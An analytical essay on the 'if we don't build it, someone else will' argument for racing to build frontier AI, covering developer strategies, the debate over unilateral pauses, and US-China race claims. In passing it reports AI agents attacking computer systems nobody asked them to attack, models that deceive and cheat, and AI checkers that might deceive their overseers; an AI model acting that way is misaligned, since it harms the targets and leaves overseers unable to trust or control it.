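# "If we don't build it, someone else will" as a justification for racing to build advanced AI

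## What "someone else will build it" asserts

"If we don't build it, someone else will" is a common defence of work on dangerous technology. Companies and governments use it to explain why they are developing, often quickly, AI systems that some of them also describe as a threat to humanity. The *replacement argument* is that we are justified in building the technology because someone else would build it if we did not. The technology here is *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building the next ones.

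An early example is an email that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, which would hire many of the fifty or so best researchers, give the technology to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and support all regulation. Musk replied that this was probably worth talking about. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the exchange from the file of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

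By late June, Altman was proposing a mission to create the first general AI, so within a month the "someone" other than Google had become Altman and Musk themselves. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Musk sued in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and lost before a jury in May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion that month.

### Who builds frontier AI, and what they fear

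*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers, including large technology groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index. Chinese companies are a major force in open-weight AI, so that figure is a rough guide to where they stand now.

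In May 2023 the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The simplest reason for the fear, the researcher Katja Grace explained in Time that year, is that developers might create agents that are much smarter than people, have goals that conflict with ours and can pursue them unaided. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

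In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He still thinks that Anthropic should build advanced AI, partly because of the good it could do, above all in medicine, and partly because of the replacement argument.

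### The parts of the argument

Altman's few lines run together several assertions that need separate support. Written out, the argument has four factual premises and a moral conclusion:

1. *The eventual claim.* Someone will build the technology sooner or later.
2. *The timing claim.* The technology will arrive about as soon whatever we do.
3. *The worse-builder claim.* Whoever would build it in our place would do so less safely or use it worse.
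4. *The no-agreement claim.* Nobody can bring the other builders to slow down or stop with us.
5. *The moral step.* Therefore we may build it.

Altman asserts the eventual claim outright. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more general version of it. The relevant evidence is about whether such machines are possible, whether people will keep wanting them enough to pay for them, and which technologies societies have chosen to leave alone. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, grants that machines can probably outdo brains but thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is avoidable, partly because rich countries have given up valuable technologies such as nuclear power out of caution. However, no observation made this century could refute the eventual claim, because its defenders can always reply that it will happen later.

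The timing claim is much easier to assess with ordinary evidence. It depends on how far ahead the leading developer is, how many others could take over its work, and how much those others rely on its published ideas, its former staff and the investment its success attracts. Altman never states this claim, and his plan is a little at odds with it, because a new project that hired many of the best fifty researchers in the field could easily have changed the pace. He might have answered that the same people would otherwise have worked for Google.

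In the email, Altman treats Google as the worse builder but doesn't say why. Musk offered a reason in court eleven years later. According to Fortune (2026), he traced the founding of OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had once called him a "specieist", a word that suggests someone who unfairly favours their own species. That is thin evidence about how a company would handle a dangerous technology. Better evidence would cover the two developers' safety records, security and internal controls or, if the rival is a state, what its government would do with the AI. The comparison also has to be with whoever would actually take the developer's place. If a careful company withdrew, its replacement might be a similar company rather than a reckless one.

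Altman's doubt that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI rests on the no-agreement claim, though his promise to support regulation suggests he did not think all shared restraint was hopeless. Applied to governments, the claim is usually that China would race whatever the United States did, so diplomacy is not worth trying. Mateusz, in a 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, describes this as the common line among advocates of racing. The relevant evidence is how rivals have behaved when one side held back, whether each could check that the others were keeping a bargain, and how earlier agreements on dangerous technology fared. Rivals' public statements are weaker evidence. In September 2026 the heads of competing AI companies were calling for restraint, but Martin warned in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that their competing incentives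 could still make a slowdown unlikely.

The moral step rests on a principle about responsibility, which no measurement could establish, and speakers rely on two different ones. Some mean that their building AI makes no difference to what happens, so nobody has grounds to blame them. This excuse depends on the timing claim, and it would work just as well if the replacement were exactly as careful as the speaker. Others, including Altman in his email, mean that their building AI makes the outcome better, which depends on the worse-builder claim. A speaker can consistently say both only in the fairly particular position where someone else would build AI just as soon but less carefully.

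One factual premise can also be true while another is false. Suppose every rival refuses to negotiate but is four years behind. Then the no-agreement claim is true and the timing claim is false. A leader who stopped would stop alone but would still delay the technology by years.

### From "eventually" to "whatever we do"

Most of the trouble comes from confusing the first two claims. Here is an invented speaker addressing a sceptical audience, with the sentence where the meaning shifts in bold:

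> Brains are physical things, and nothing in physics forbids a better one. The rewards for building one are enormous, and every year more people know how. It may take ten years or a hundred, but somebody will eventually build one. **So it is coming whatever we do.** Nothing would change if we slowed down, so we may as well go ahead.

The audience can agree with everything before the bold sentence, and with the bold sentence itself if it means that nothing we do will keep the technology away forever. But the last sentence follows only if the bold sentence means that nothing we do will change *when* the technology arrives. The speaker has argued only for the first, weaker claim. He allowed earlier that the wait might be ten years or a hundred, but by the end he ignores the possibility that our actions affect which.

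D(build) is the date on which someone first builds the technology if we take part, and D(refrain) is the date if we do not. The eventual claim is true if both dates exist, while the timing claim also requires them to be nearly the same. The difference, D(refrain) − D(build), is our *counterfactual effect* on the date. In general, an actor's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if it does something and what would have happened if it had not.

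If a company would finish in 2030, and without it the next developer would finish in 2033, the company brings the date forward by three years. If the next developer would finish later in 2030, the company brings it forward by only a few months. The eventual claim is true in both cases, because somebody builds the technology either way. The company can also affect how safely someone builds the technology and what they do with it, which is the subject of the worse-builder claim.

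Borretti describes the same mistake of inferring that we might as well do something today because it will happen eventually. He compares it to reasoning that since I shall die some day, I may as well die now. He proposes replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. The claim that general AI is 5-inevitable is at least testable.

Adding a deadline is an improvement, but it still doesn't amount to the timing claim. If the technology is 10-inevitable, it will arrive within ten years whatever we do, but our restraint could still delay its arrival by six years, from year three to year nine.

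Whether the two dates count as "about as soon" depends on what people could do with the time between them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it making their systems safe. If he is right, a delay of eighteen months is a large effect, and anyone relying on the timing claim has to show that the gap is much smaller than that.

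It also matters who "we" are. In such arguments, as Grace observed in Time, the word usually means researchers in the West, and sometimes the staff of a single company. Each of three companies might truly say that its own withdrawal would barely change when advanced AI arrives, even if the withdrawal of all three would delay it by years. "We" can also mean everybody. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by Altman and Amodei, picks out a long sentence in which Altman tells the story of computing with an indefinite "we" that includes all of humanity across all of history. If "we" means everybody, there is no "someone else", and no particular company whose decision the reader might question.

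### Building, and building fast

The replacement argument can be used to justify building the technology at all, or building it quickly. Amodei separates the two: he thinks declining to build gives up AI's benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building too fast is reckless. His strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that careful practices are possible and to press other companies into copying them by competing for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he denied that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

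Racing to build AI is a different policy from simply building it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) A racer therefore prioritizes avoiding any rule or promise that might slow its own work, and slowing down its competitors. The same argument appears in disputes about regulation. Lawfare reports that when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the head of a technology trade group called the measure important in the race against China. Most state rules would not stop anyone from building AI, so the argument there was about pace.

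Building may be justified if the world is better with this builder among the others. The case for speed also requires that whoever arrives second loses most of the good they hoped to do. Amodei thinks his company can still lead others to do better when it is behind, though less strongly. That is a reason to want the lead, but a weak reason to want it whatever the sacrifice. Coming second would be far worse if the first state to get there could dominate all the others. Even then, rivals' hurrying does not show that hurrying is worthwhile. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace describes cities straining to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

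Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also distinguish a government that races because winning is good for its own country from one that races because its winning is better for the world. In the first case, the worse-builder claim requires only that the rival's winning be worse for that country. This is much easier to show than that it would be worse for the world, but the rival can make the same claim with equal justification.

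The case for speed also fits awkwardly with the timing claim. Suppose that a company will finish three years before anyone else, and that the others' progress does not depend on it. Then its participation brings the technology forward by three years, the same length as its lead. A company therefore cannot justify hurrying by the long lead it would gain and also claim that hurrying does not affect when the technology arrives. It can, though, gain the lead and then use it up by pausing near the end to test the system, finishing only just ahead of the next developer. It is uncertain whether companies would actually wait. Amodei acknowledges part of the difficulty when he writes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

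### The main positions

Developers such as Amodei hold that because many actors can build powerful AI, a careful company reduces the danger by being one of them. Many politicians in Washington, from both parties, hold that the United States must stay ahead because China would otherwise lead. Mateusz and other critics reply that an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest and that states should seek cooperation instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) urges the United States to work on safety both alone and with others. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, rejects the premise that AGI is inevitable and proposes that people not build it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, regards inevitability as a story that helps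 keep AI on its present course.

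## The developers' case for having careful builders at the front

For a decade, people who founded AI companies partly out of fear of AI have made much the same case. They argue that someone will build the technology, so it had better be someone who takes the danger seriously, and that such a person can do little from the outside. In a 2015 email, Altman made only the first of these two points. OpenAI added the second in its 2018 charter, saying it had to be at the cutting edge itself because arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough. It also promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

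Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained why people worried about AI would build it. It argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers without access to such systems would struggle to make progress on them. It also acknowledged that perhaps nobody would find a way to make advanced AI safe, in which case its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm.

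In 2026 Amodei still defends building AI partly for its benefits, as well as for the danger of leaving it to authoritarian powers. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. This argument is separate from the replacement argument and in tension with it. If someone else would build the technology just as soon and use it just as well, patients would get the same cures at the same time without Anthropic. A company that declines to build AI harms patients only if its decision delays the technology or leaves it with someone who would use it worse.

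### What a place at the front is good for

The simplest advantage of a lead is time. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for three months to examine a worrying model and still be first when it resumes, whereas a company only a week ahead would lose its place.

Being at the front also gives careful developers access to the systems that most need study. Amodei recalls thinking in 2023 that a pause made little sense, because the models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive much. Studying the dangers of advanced AI on them would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so experiments on them are much more informative.

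This is a good reason for safety researchers to work with powerful models, but a weaker one for any particular company to build them. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so people can evidently study a model their employer did not make, although somebody has to make it first. A company a few months behind the leader also has models about as strong as the leader's were a few months ago. Amodei calls the current models an almost endless source of insight, which suggests that researchers could stay busy for some time without stronger ones.

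Amodei's "race to the top" is a third advantage, and it explains why Anthropic thinks it has to make money. If a careful company went bankrupt, its rivals would conclude that they couldn't afford to be careful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It is hard to be more certain than that, because those competitors have also faced new laws, alarming incidents and pressure from their own staff, any of which might have led them to adopt the same practices.

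Lastly, success brings influence over the law, which CA23 also counts in the strategy's favour. Legislators want to hear from the people who build the systems, and a company that already follows a practice can show them that a rule requiring it would be workable. Amodei cites his Senate testimony of July 2023 as an example of Anthropic's efforts to get AI regulated. But a company can also use its influence to push for weak laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) examined a draft AI bill of Anthropic's that leaked in autumn 2026. He found it stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, the bill it modified, and weaker in others. He did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

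Only the first of the four advantages strictly requires a company to lead the race. The other three require it to be good enough that researchers, rivals and politicians take notice, and a close second might be good enough.

### Plan A and Plan C

Scott Alexander, a writer who does not run an AI company, gives the fullest recent defence of staying in the race. In *Against SURA* (2026), he adapts plans from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sorts them into two kinds.

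Plan A is a global pause on AI development, hopefully for decades. People would use the time to work on *alignment* (getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend), on raising human intelligence, or on making the pause permanent.

Plan C is for a world where nobody manages to arrange such a pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously stay as far ahead of the others as they can. When they are on the brink of superintelligence, they pause together and "burn the lead", using all the time it gives them for alignment research. They wait until then so that they can use very advanced AIs as both research subjects and assistants. They release the result at the last moment before a less careful company overtakes them. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race can't be stopped.

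In an invented example, Ash and Birch are careful companies and Cedar is not. Ash will reach the brink of building advanced AI in January, Birch in February and Cedar in June.

- If Ash alone is willing to wait, it has one month before Birch overtakes it.
- If Ash and Birch pause together, Ash has five months and Birch has four. Persuading a competitor to care about alignment can therefore be worth more than outrunning it.
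- If both companies shut down today, Cedar arrives in June and releases its system at once. Nobody has spent any time studying a system on the brink.

Superintelligence arrives in June whether the careful companies follow Plan C or shut down. Either choice delays it by five months compared with a race in which Ash releases its system in January, but Plan C puts the delay where Alexander thinks it is most useful. He therefore does not have to claim that stopping would have no effect on the date. The comparison assumes that Cedar's date is fixed. If Cedar would have needed until the following January without Ash's published ideas and former staff, an early enough shutdown would have delayed superintelligence by another seven months.

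Alexander uses "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", to name the view that stopping is the only ethical course, whatever anyone else does. On this view, careful companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees should resign, including those who work on alignment or think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to continue.

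Alexander objects that each of these steps weakens Plan C. A company that stops gives up its lead, and the alignment researchers who resign are the people a company would need to use its lead well. He thinks these steps raise the chance of Plan A by a tiny amount, if at all. By his account, until about 2023 most people in the AI safety movement thought a global pause very unlikely and prepared for something like Plan C. ChatGPT then drew the public's attention to AI, and a pause became easier to imagine. Alexander thinks the movement was right to put more effort into a pause but has since gone too far. He says newer members do not know that anybody ever took Plan C seriously.

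### How much stopping would have to achieve

A little algebra, which is not Alexander's own, shows where the disagreement lies. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause if the careful companies stay in the race. Let *a* be the chance that things go well given a pause, *c* the chance that they go well without a pause but with careful companies in front, and *n* the chance that they go well with neither. If the careful companies stop and campaign, the chance of a pause rises by *d*, but they are no longer there if it fails. Stopping is then the better choice only if

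*d* × (*a* − *n*) > (1 − *p*) × (*c* − *n*).

The left side is the gain from making a pause more likely, and the right side is the loss in the worlds where no pause would have come anyway.

With invented numbers, let *p* be 10%, *a* 90%, *c* 50% and *n* 30%. Stopping must then raise the chance of a global pause by more than 30 percentage points, from 10% to over 40%, which would be a very large effect for one or two companies to have. If careful companies improve the odds only from 30% to 35%, an increase of more than 7.5 points is enough. Most of the argument is therefore about *c* − *n*, the difference that careful builders make when there is no pause, and people who disagree about that will disagree about SURA even if they agree about politics.

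Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, lists four assumptions on which, as he reads Alexander, the case for SURA depends. One is that alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C's conditions, meaning that *c* is barely above *n*. Two others are that racing uses up valuable time and that resignations help bring about a pause. The fourth is that racing towards superintelligence is wrong in itself, which falls outside the algebra because the odds won't sway someone who believes it. Mowshowitz rejects most of Alexander's case but agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which humanity survives involve Plan C. He calls this Alexander's best point.

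The algebra also allows only two options, stopping for good or not stopping at all. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for a pause that ends if nobody else joins, because a company could try one without permanently giving up its place.

### Disarmament, war and party politics

The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that Plan C amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for the good side to win. Alexander answered with four analogies, which Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes in full:

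- Both big American parties lie and have bad people among their leaders. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and does not want their candidates to drop out halfway through a race and hand it to the Republicans.
- War is evil, and countries should go to great lengths to avoid it. He would still not ask Ukraine to surrender, or good people to desert its army.
- He would welcome a treaty under which everyone gave up nuclear weapons, but does not think any country should scrap all of its own while its enemies keep theirs.
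- He hates Twitter and wishes that nobody used it. He stays, because if honest people left, bad ones would dominate the discussion.

In each analogy, a harmful contest will continue no matter who withdraws, and withdrawing helps the worse side. Alexander insists on bargaining first, preferably for a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and otherwise for a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The analogies are about what to do if both fail, and he says that none of them is perfect.

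They show that refusing to take part in something bad is not always right, but they leave out what is most unusual about the AI case. A Ukrainian victory would be good for Ukraine, whereas a careful company's victory is good only if the company can control what it has built. If it can't, the result could be as bad as if the other side had won. Pace's own analogies reflect this difference. In one, two countries each race to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to end human life, the second to stop the first, and he asks whether anybody should reward the second for its plans.

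Nuclear disarmament is in some ways the closest of the four, since the weapons could kill nearly everyone and each side keeps them because the other does. But a country can deter its enemies with nuclear weapons for decades without firing one. Plan C ends with the careful companies releasing a superintelligence, which they cannot hold back because Cedar is about to release one too.

### Who can afford to be careful

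The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the start-up Mechanize, reaches Alexander's conclusion with much less fear of AI. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. The risks he does take seriously are ones that companies can reduce by monitoring their models more closely during training, or by delaying when something looks dangerous. Such measures are expensive, and a company will probably take them because its leaders believe in them rather than because they are profitable. To afford them, the company needs a lead over at least the trailing companies and enough market power to charge more than its costs without losing its customers.

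Suppose two companies sell nearly identical models and competition has pushed the price down to what the models cost to provide. If one adds 10% to its costs by monitoring its training runs, it has to either raise its price and lose customers or keep its price and lose money. A company with a clearly better model can charge more and pay for the monitoring out of the difference. Decker argues that if the leaders paused today, the trailing companies would catch up and companies would take more risks.

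This argument is in some tension with the race to the top. If customers reward safety, a careful company can pay for it without market power. If the company does need market power, its rivals have little commercial reason to copy its precautions. Both accounts could still be right, but about different safety measures. A bank will pay extra for a model that does not leak its data, but it never sees how closely the developer watched the training run. The race to the top would then spread the precautions that customers notice, while the others would depend on developers with both the spare money and the conviction to take them.

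Decker also thinks a pause now would waste the lead. He compares it to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, which he thinks looks silly in hindsight. The comparison is a fair warning about stopping too early, though a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never comes. But the same argument could be made every year, since next year's models will always be more worth studying than this year's. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 and now wants slower progress. Decker would wait longer, and Alexander would wait until the brink, which the companies would have to recognize before they crossed it.

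Decker also argues that nobody will ever know that they have solved alignment, because the AIs that people use to check other AIs could be deceiving them. He objects to pausing on these grounds, since a pause that lasts until the problem is solved would never end. But this is also a problem for Plan C, because a company using up its lead could not tell when it had solved alignment either. It would release its system when Cedar got close, whether or not the system was ready.

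### The premises, stated so that they can be tested

Not everyone who makes the case relies on all of these. A company that only wants to influence its rivals doesn't need the first two.

1. *When a careful company reaches the brink, the nearest company that would not wait is months behind.* The gaps between competing models are a measure of this. CA23, who thinks that Anthropic is in practice following something like Plan C, expects it to have less than a month.
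2. *The careful companies will actually stop and use up their lead.* A company that has already delayed a profitable model for safety's sake, at a time when a rival stood to gain, has given some evidence of this. A promise to do it later is much weaker evidence.
3. *The research can succeed in the time available.* Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if they go well beyond that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If known faults keep returning in new models after developers have tried to train them out, that counts against the premise.
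4. *The careful companies do not speed up the others by more than the time they gain.* In the example, this means that Cedar would have arrived in about June even if Ash and Birch had never existed.
5. *Rivals adopt safety practices because a careful company did so first.* The dates on which each company adopted a practice would help here, especially where no law required it and no accident had just happened.
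6. *The laws that careful companies help to pass are stricter than the ones legislators would have passed without them.* Their draft bills and lobbying records are the place to look.
7. *The careful companies are more careful than whoever would replace them.* This is the worse-builder claim, for which safety records and internal controls are the best evidence.

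## The governments' case that a rival state will get there first

When American officials make the replacement argument, the "someone else" is China, whereas a company usually has several competitors in mind, some of them about as careful as itself. The officials worry more about how China would use advanced AI than about how carefully it would build it.

Politicians talked about an AI race with China for years without making clear whether they meant more than economic competition. According to Mateusz, the stakes rose in 2024, largely because of two essays. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended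 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain such an advantage.

### What American officials have said

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also accused some authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

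The Trump administration set out its policy that July in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In the epigraph, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In the opening lines, which Asia Times quotes, the administration compares the contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

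Having the largest ecosystem is a different contest from being first to superintelligence. It is mostly a matter of market share, which a country can win one year and lose the next. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, treats the two as separate ways to win, and thinks China already leads in the open-weight models that other developers build on. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of models, three billion times in six months. A country that comes second in market share loses money and influence, but one that comes second to superintelligence might lose its independence. Officials talk about "winning" in both cases, so an audience can easily respond to a policy about market share with the alarm that suits a race to superintelligence. The space race is a reassuring comparison, since the Soviet Union still had its missiles after losing the race to the moon.

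### The White House's answer to Amodei

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the possibility of guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he posted a day later that the idea of AI destroying the world was a hoax and that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

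In the same posts, Trump wrote that Xi Jinping, China's president, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Such an announcement would support the no-agreement claim, but Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Trump did not say where Xi had made it. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position.

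Two of Trump's advisers told AI companies to stop on their own if they were frightened of their technology. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told AI leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected them of wanting rules that would hobble newer rivals, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). A week later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, argued on television that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider.

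This is hard to reconcile with Trump's answer. If slowing down loses the race to China, it does so whether companies slow by choice or by law. Sacks and Kratsios could reply that another American company would replace any that stopped, which is the company version of the replacement argument. That reply might work if only Anthropic wanted to slow down. But Altman and Musk had agreed with Amodei, and the three men's companies build most of America's frontier models (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The advisers may have doubted that any of them would stop.

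The administration had also held back American AI. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The officials evidently thought that some delay was an acceptable risk.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but thought that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, wanted Congress to act so that the country could slow down. Neither proposed concrete steps.

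### What Chinese officials say they want

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and sets targets for how widely people adopt AI devices and agents. Neither document makes reaching superintelligence first a goal.

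In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and warned that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order in China. RTL Today reports that he singled out models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, for their hacking abilities.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). The ministry had some reason to be suspicious, because in the essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Chinese state media called the slowdown a plan to contain China, while Trump called it a conspiracy that helped China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).

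Mateusz judged in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had not stated a clear view on seeking AI that could dominate the world. The party treated AI as one priority among many and seemed mostly interested in particular applications. This is only moderate evidence about China's intentions, because a government might keep such an aim secret, or adopt it later once the technology looked close. But if China is not yet trying to build superintelligence, it would probably take longer to overtake a United States that slowed down than the officials suppose.

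### The argument in full

Taken together, the American statements suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Advanced AI may give the first state to have it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.
2. China is close enough behind to get there first if the United States slows down.
3. China will not stop, whatever the United States does.
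4. It would be far worse for China to hold this advantage than for the United States to hold it.

Therefore the United States should not slow down.

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean an advantage great enough for "complete world domination". This is much more than being the strongest country. The United States has been the strongest for decades without being able to dictate to China.

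Mateusz divides the first premise further. AI that confers such an advantage might be possible in principle, but the United States might not be able to build it soon enough to justify the investment. Even if it can, racing is the right choice only if it remains the best option after rivals react. The United States could build such AI before China and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

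The second premise also limits how much speed the argument can justify. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses a passage in which Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger but concludes only that democracies must not slow down by more than their lead. If that lead is seven months, the average Epoch AI found, American companies could spend several months testing their models and still be ahead. An official might answer that nobody can measure a secret Chinese project, so using up the whole lead would be reckless. That is a good reason to keep a margin, but it doesn't show that the United States can't delay at all.

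### From a better model to a stronger army

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. The military importance of a lead depends on whether one side can do something to its rival that the rival cannot prevent, and whether it can still do so after the next model comes out.

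For most weapons, a country with a better AI model still has to build and deploy what the model designs. Suppose an American model can design a much better military drone in January 2030, and a Chinese model can do the same in August. The United States then needs two years to find the minerals, equip the factories and train the units, while China needs one because it has more factories already making similar parts. The Chinese drones are ready in August 2031, five months before the American ones, even though the Chinese model came seven months later. These numbers are invented, and better AI could also speed up the building of factories. But a lead in models is worth most to a country that also has the energy, manufacturing and armed forces to use it.

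Cyberattack is the clearest exception, because an attacker can copy software in minutes. Bauschard grants that if China could break into American weapons and infrastructure with AI that American systems could not detect, it would have a serious strategic advantage. A few months' lead might be enough to do great damage. But to dominate a nuclear power, the attacker would also have to disable or intercept nearly all of its nuclear weapons to stop it from retaliating. If software alone could not do this, the attacker would have to build large numbers of sensors and interceptors before the defender caught up.

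The best reply to all this is that AI may soon do most of the research that improves AI. If it made research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would amount to almost six years of progress at the old pace. The leading country might then design weapons its rival did not understand, and robots to build them quickly. The rival would speed up too when it reached the same point, but perhaps too late. Mateusz answers that nobody knows what would set off such a feedback loop, where it would end or whether it would arrive in time. Since AI already does a growing share of AI research, this answer is weaker than it was in early 2025. But many steps would remain between faster research and world domination, and the physical steps may be the slow ones.

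Mateusz also points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still could not impose the government it wanted. These wars are good evidence that it is difficult to impose values on another country by morally acceptable means. But a state with fewer scruples could do it with a smaller advantage. The examples therefore cast more doubt on what the United States would gain by winning the race than on what it might suffer if a ruthless rival won.

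Bauschard's most important question is why, if AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies irrelevant, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. He accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when China comes up. This is a little unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they did not, they could use it to dominate democracies. The objection applies more strongly to Trump, who thinks that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, even though hurrying to win leaves a government less time to make sure it can control its AI.

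The first premise also gives the trailing state a reason to attack. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, they might attack before that happened. In a March 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that China could move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort. A long lead would give American developers time to be careful, but it could frighten China more than a short one.

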